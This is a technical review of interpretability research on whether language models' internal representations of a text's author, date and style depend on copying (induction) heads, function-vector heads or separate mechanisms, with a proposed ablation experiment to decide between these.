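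Hapax weakens the stepping-stone explanation, because function-vector and concept heads still formed there and removing the function-vector heads still harmed abstract learning. Yin and Steinhardt's observation can still be correct, since copying is useful early in ordinary training and a head may learn it first and change later. A model that gains little from copying can apparently develop the same kind of head another way, although the few induction heads left in Hapax could have helped.

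## Do representations of date, author and style depend on copying mechanisms?

A text's author and date, like the rule behind a set of examples in a prompt, are hidden properties that help predict the next word. The same attention heads might infer all three. The ablations of induction heads and function-vector heads didn't test this, because they measured copying and few-shot accuracy rather than the scores of probes for authors or dates.

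### Three hypotheses

A model that seems to have a sense of style may be mostly copying. After an author has written "whilst", an induction head makes another "whilst" more likely, and so does inferring who is writing. Copying and inference lead to different predictions for words that haven't appeared yet. Suppose author A from the earlier example also writes "colour" rather than "color" 90 percent of the time, and author B does so 10 percent of the time. One "whilst" raises the probability of A to 0.75, so a model that infers the author raises the probability it assigns to "colour" from 0.50 to 0.70, while a model that only copies stays at 0.50.

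A second hypothesis, shared inference, is that the same attention heads infer both authors and tasks. Function-vector heads are the obvious candidates because their output summarises the task.

The attributes may also come from separate processes. A model might retrieve a date from a name and identify an author by adding up small differences in vocabulary, without using the attention heads that matter for few-shot tasks.

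| Hypothesis | Probe score without induction heads | Probe score without function-vector heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Falls, mainly on texts that repeat words | Changes little |
| Shared inference | Changes little | Falls along with few-shot accuracy |
| Separate processes | Changes little | Changes little |

Copying is an unlikely explanation for the dates of named works, because the prompt "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody" contains no earlier text to copy a date from. Garg reports that probes for places also capture more than spelling, which accounts for half to two thirds of the raw R² for places in the world and the United States. The probes recover 63 to 77 percent of the possible improvement over spelling alone. Removing previous-token heads might still lower such scores, but that wouldn't support the copying hypothesis, because these heads help assemble names from several tokens.

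Literary passages repeat words, so copying is more plausible there. The shuffling experiments show that vocabulary alone can separate two novels, but they don't show which attention heads move this information to the last token.

A model may also form its representation of an attribute before it copies anything. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) studied how models classify a text from labelled examples. The model first encodes each text in a linear form that holds enough information for the task, then copies labels. Disabling these steps seriously harms performance, although models also have some parallel ways of doing the task. If the labels in a prompt were authors' names, removing the attention heads that copy labels might stop the model from naming the author without making a probe on the passage less accurate.

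### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) provides the theory behind shared inference. Xie and colleagues argue that a model that has only learned to continue documents can learn a task from a prompt because each document has a hidden "concept", such as its format or topic, which the model must infer to predict later sentences well. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", a model can recognise the pattern of short biographies and continue with "Polish".

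The mixture formula is the same as the one for authors, with a concept replacing the author. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) makes this parallel explicit by letting the hidden variable be either a style of writing or the weights of a regression that generated the numbers in the prompt.

In the formal version, each training document has one concept $\theta$. It sets the probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token from each. A prompt contains $n$ examples that share a concept $\theta^*$, with a delimiter such as a line break between them. The evidence in the prompt multiplies the odds on a rival concept $\theta$, relative to $\theta^*$, by

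$$\exp\left(n\,r_n(\theta)\right), \qquad r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\log\frac{p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta)}{p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta^*)}$$

If $r_n$ settles at a negative value, the rival's odds shrink exponentially with the number of examples.

The difficulty is that prompts are strange documents. In a real biography, "German" leads to "physicist" and not to "Mahatma Gandhi", so every jump between examples can be misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues prove that predictions still become optimal as the number of examples grows, provided that for every rival concept

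$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta) > \varepsilon_{\text{start}} + \varepsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

The left side is the average evidence against the rival, in log odds, from the $k$ tokens of one example. The right side is an upper bound on how much the start of an example and the delimiter can mislead. If each token contributes 0.3 and the errors can reach 2, examples of five tokens contribute only 1.5, so the guarantee fails. Examples of ten tokens contribute 3, for an average net gain of at least 1 per example. With a gain of 1 each, ten examples multiply the odds on the right concept by about 22,000.

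The theorem needs several further assumptions:

- The model fits its training distribution perfectly.
- The prompt's concept is one of the concepts in the training data.
- The delimiter marks the boundary clearly and isn't much more likely under one concept than another.
- Examples begin roughly as text after a delimiter begins in training.
- Under the prompt's concept, any hidden state can follow any other and every token is possible. The prior excludes no concept.

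Real prompts often violate these assumptions. An arrow between input and output is more typical of code or notes than of biographies, so it is evidence about the concept rather than a neutral divider. The Stanford AI Lab's summary of the theory lists inputs, outputs, the mapping between them and formatting as parts of a prompt that can provide information. Natural language also has rules that forbid many transitions, and users invent tasks that no training document contains.

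Xie and colleagues tested the theory on small models trained on artificial documents with five concepts. The models learned from examples in the prompt, but they failed to do so when the training data had only one concept or random transitions, or when the prompts used concepts absent from the training data.

They also trained LSTMs, recurrent networks that have no attention heads. With the smallest vocabulary and 64 examples of ten tokens each, an LSTM reached 95.8 percent accuracy, compared with 84.7 percent for the largest transformer. The Bayesian account therefore describes what a good predictor computes, whatever its components. It could hold for both authors and tasks even if a transformer used different heads for each.

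### Mixtures of tasks and personas

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, looked for Bayesian probabilities in the activations themselves. In one experiment, they trained small transformers on rolls of biased dice, where each sequence came from one die and the model had to infer which. The task vector $\theta_k$ for die $k$ is the average activation after a long sequence from that die, minus the average over all dice. After a shorter sequence, the activation is approximately

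$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_k \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t}$$

where $\mu_t$ is the average at position $t$ and $\nu_{s_t}$ depends only on the current token. The weights $\beta_{t,k}$ add up to 1 and come close to the probability of each die given the rolls so far. When a sequence came from a die outside the training set, the models could also use directions nearly perpendicular to the task vectors, but only if they had trained on enough different dice.

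The researchers then applied this analysis to personas in a language model post-trained to follow instructions. As evidence about the persona accumulated in the prompt, the weights changed much as Bayesian probabilities would. A persona is much closer to an author than a die is, so this supports the idea that models represent tasks and personal attributes in a similar form. The analysis doesn't identify the heads that compute the weights, and different heads can write two attributes even when both are linear and appear in the same layers.

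The definition of a function vector matters here too. Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, define it for a one-layer model as an average over the $N$ tokens $z_i$ of the context:

$$\varphi_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_1(z_i)$$

If $\lambda_1$ gives each word its log odds for George Eliot over Virginia Woolf, $\varphi_1$ is the average evidence per word. A model that only pools vocabulary cues would therefore have a function vector for the author. Under this definition, shared inference and separate processes differ only in which heads pool the cues, and theory alone can't determine which heads do.

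In a deeper model, each layer can use the summary from earlier layers to select what to collect next. Raj and Reddy show that this helps when the hidden variable has a tree-like structure. They confirmed the mechanism in small trained transformers by swapping the attention keys. Authorship might have such a structure, with period and genre narrowing the candidates first, but their experiments used linear regression.

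### A grid of words

The theory of Xie and colleagues doesn't cover concepts that are missing from the training data. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) built a task around such a concept. They placed unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "milk" at random on a four-by-four grid, then generated a random walk across it. They gave Llama-3.1-8B only the list of words from the walk, in which each word is a neighbour of the one before.

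For each word, they averaged the activations from its occurrences among the latest 50 tokens. As the list grew longer, a plot of these averages along their two main directions of variation came to resemble the grid. To measure the resemblance, they used the Dirichlet energy

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2$$

where $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. It reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at predicting valid next words. Park and colleagues concluded that the model reorganises its representations to match the grid and that this allows it to do the task.

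New structure doesn't necessarily replace the structure a model learned in training. When the words were the seven weekdays, arranged in a ring in scrambled order, the two main directions in the model's representations still showed the ordinary week, and the next two showed the new ring.

The researchers considered whether simple copying could explain the model's accuracy. If a model could name a valid neighbour for every word it had seen once, its expected accuracy after $l$ words would be

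$$1-\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l}$$

where $n$ is the number of different words. For 50 words, this gives 0.64 after 50 steps and 0.87 after 100. Llama's accuracy instead rose slowly at first and then much faster, and a version that requires two sightings of a word didn't fit either. But both baselines assume perfect copying once a word has appeared often enough, whereas real induction heads may improve gradually.

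Other researchers repeated the grid experiment, removing 32 of the model's 1,024 attention heads in each test. Removing the strongest induction heads made the model much worse at predicting valid words, but the grid remained visible in its activations. When they removed the strongest previous-token heads, accuracy stopped improving with more context and the grid broke up. Removing random heads had little effect on accuracy.

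In their explanation, the model doesn't need a map, because any word that followed "apple" earlier is a neighbour of "apple" and an induction circuit only has to recall it. They describe the grid as a by-product of previous-token heads, which mix some of the preceding word into each activation. The preceding word is always a neighbour, so the average activation for "apple" contains a little of each word next to it. The researchers started with 16 random vectors, mixed each one with its neighbours once, and got a clear grid. Their account doesn't yet explain why the grid appears only late in the sequence, even though previous-token heads are active from the start.

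Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B could use the grid for anything else in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. When the walk was part of the model's own reply, the models reliably continued it. When the walk was in the user's message and the model had to continue it in a new reply, they did much worse, even though the grid was at least as clear in their activations. This fits the copying explanation, because at the start of a reply the token that an induction head would match is no longer the last word of the walk.

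In a second task, examples defined a rule such as "move two places down the grid", and the model had to apply it to a new word. The open models reached only about 40 percent accuracy in the better cases. Some exceeded 75 percent when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the rule itself wasn't the main obstacle. The closed reasoning models tested had some success but weren't reliable.

The grid experiments are close to the test needed for authorship probes. Removing induction heads harmed the model's predictions but left the readable structure in place, so neither result can be inferred from the other. A similar by-product could affect style probes that average activations over a passage. Previous-token heads would leave traces of which words follow which, and authors differ in these patterns, so a probe could use the traces to tell authors apart even if the model computed nothing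 about the author.

### A conceptual subspace in Llama-3.1 70B

In other tasks, models do use the structure they form from a prompt. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1 70B descriptions paired with the matching words, such as "Earth's natural satellite" with "moon", followed by a new description. The model found the right word 74.6 percent of the time after one example and 88.0 percent after 24.

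The researchers looked for directions in which the arrangement of the concepts stays the same from the middle layers to the late ones. They call the space these directions span the conceptual subspace. To test whether the model uses it, they corrupted one part of the prompt and restored only the part of the activation that lies in this subspace, using its value from an intact run. Near the middle of the network, this recovered up to 91 percent of the lost log probability when they had corrupted the examples' descriptions, up to 88 percent for the examples' words and up to 98 percent for the new description. Random subspaces of the same size recovered much less.

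Removing the subspace at the most sensitive layers cut the probability of the right word to less than 37 percent of its former value (a drop of more than 1 in log probability). The model could still do part of the task, so it must have other ways of doing it.

Xu and colleagues then restored the output of one attention head at a time. The heads that mattered when the examples were corrupt were mostly in layers 17 to 40 of 80. These heads attended mainly to the examples before layer 38 and to the new description after about layer 40. In the early and middle layers, heads with a significant effect also wrote more strongly into the subspace than other heads, and in directions that better matched its contents.

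This is good evidence that particular heads gather information from a prompt and write it into a representation that the model uses. But the evidence linking the heads to the subspace is the size and direction of their outputs. Removing the heads and checking whether the subspace still forms would be a stronger test. The heads also may not be function-vector heads, whose averaged outputs can't contain a particular answer. When Xu and colleagues corrupted the examples, they restored output from an intact prompt with the same new description, so that output could contain the answer itself. The hidden property in their main task was the meaning of a description, which is quite different from who wrote it.

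### How models use a year in the prompt

The most detailed evidence about dates comes from prompts that state a year. For example, the correct continuation of "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" depends on whether the year is 2010 or 2020. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) studied how the year affects which continuation four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters produce. They blocked attention to the year from one part of the prompt at a time and found two routes by which the year influences the answer.

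In one route, information about the year moves to the name's position in the early and middle layers, so the activation at "Ronaldo" favours his team for that year. Swapping this activation between prompts for two years raised one team's score and lowered the other's, but hardly changed the scores of his teams from other years. An average "year" component estimated from other people produced at most about a quarter of this effect, so most of the change is specific to the person.

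In the other route, the last token reads the year directly, from the middle layers onward. Niwa and colleagues transferred only this signal from one prompt to the other, which restored 37 to 49 percent of the preference for the right answer. When they held the MLPs at the last token fixed, the effect almost disappeared. Attention therefore brings the year to the last token, and the MLPs there turn it into a preference for a team.

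The two effects are roughly additive, and both contribute to the answers to most questions. The route through the name contributes 64 to 75 percent for political offices but only 20 to 46 percent for sports teams.

The researchers also examined which heads carry information from the name to the last token. They selected heads whose attention to the name changed most with the relation, such as "played for", and heads for which it changed most with the year. Then they removed what each group reads from the name:

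| Heads | Correct answers that changed (%) |
|---|---|
| Most sensitive to the relation | 52–67 |
| Most sensitive to the year | 2–5 |
| Random, with matched contributions | 8–12 |

The low figure for year-sensitive heads is compatible with the finding by Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, that some "temporal heads" matter for facts about particular years. Niwa and colleagues removed only what a head reads from the name, whereas Park, Yoon and colleagues completely disabled heads that attend strongly to the year. Disabling two such heads in Llama 2 lowered the average probability of the right answer from 29.7 to 25.6 percent for facts that change over time, but only from 61.8 to 61.7 percent for facts that don't. In Phi-3-mini, disabling a single head lowered the probability for facts that change over time from 35.4 to 26.0 percent.

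A third experiment, in *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026), looked at features instead of heads. It used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but approximate an MLP's computation. Removing features that respond to many different periods stopped the model from giving answers for the stated year, while removing random features didn't. Removing the multi-period features also made the answers much worse in general, so these features may do more than handle time.

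These results favour separate processes for dates, and they agree with the earlier finding that a model retrieves a verb's tense from a year much as it recalls a fact. But they are indirect evidence about the date probes, because all three experiments measure how a stated year affects an answer, whereas a probe on "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody" reads a year that the prompt doesn't mention.

### Three heads for six personas

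Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) provide the closest head-level evidence on style in *Steering at the Source*. They studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with six personas, including humorous, passionate, sycophantic and evil. For each persona, they subtracted the average activation under a neutral system prompt from the average under a prompt to adopt the persona. The direction of this difference changed abruptly at one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen, or 19 for one persona, and layer 14 in Llama) and then stayed stable.

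To find the heads responsible, they computed how much each head in that layer contributes to the layer's overall persona direction:

$$s_i = \left\langle f(o_i)\,W_i,\; f(\mathrm{Attn}) \right\rangle$$

Here $f$ takes the difference between the two kinds of prompt, $o_i$ is the output of head $i$, and $W_i$ maps that output into the residual stream. The same three heads stood out for all six personas. Steering only these heads strengthened the persona, with less damage to the text's coherence than steering the whole residual stream.

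These heads help control a model's writing style when an instruction specifies one. Recognising someone else's style without being told about it is a different task and may involve different heads. The style heads could overlap with function-vector heads, since a persona prompt is a kind of task description. Both kinds occur in the middle of the network, but that doesn't show that they overlap.

### The missing ablation

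A literature search found no experiment that removes induction heads or function-vector heads and then retests a probe for a text's author, its date, its language or a chatbot's user. It also found no study that compares style or persona vectors with function vectors, or that tracks both through training. Language heads and training dynamics deserve a separate search.

The closest result for language is the translation experiment, where moving the outputs of function-vector heads between prompts changed the target language. We don't know whether those heads also help a model recognise the language of an ordinary passage.

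To test this for authorship, researchers could remove the copying heads while a model reads passages by known authors, fit new probes to the resulting activations, and compare their scores with those of probes fitted after removing random heads. New probes are essential because an old probe may fail only because the activations have shifted. *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes the related point that deleting the direction a probe uses doesn't delete the information, which a new probe may still find.

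Even then, an unchanged score could be misleading if some copying heads remained. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), removing the five heads that standard tests identified as induction heads eliminated only 60.8 percent of a model's gain from repeated text. Removing a larger group, identified from the model's weights, eliminated nearly all of it, although the other heads in the group had almost no effect individually. In bigger models, such a group can contain more than half of the heads in a layer, so the control must remove the same number of randomly chosen heads.

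It would also help to trace probes back to the features that feed them. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) did this for probes of toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in Llama-3.2-1B. Some of the features were quite general, such as a feature in layer 1 for French names and text and another for common English function words. Probes separated Eliot from Woolf in the same model, so this method could show whether those probes depend on character names, function words or something closer to an author's style.

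The Hapax models allow a test without ablation, because they were trained on ordinary text with much less reward for copying. Researchers could fit the same author and date probes to a Hapax model and to its ordinary counterpart. If the scores matched on passages from unfamiliar books, that would suggest the representations can develop without strong copying. If the Hapax scores were lower only on passages that repeat many words, that would be the first direct support for the copying hypothesis.
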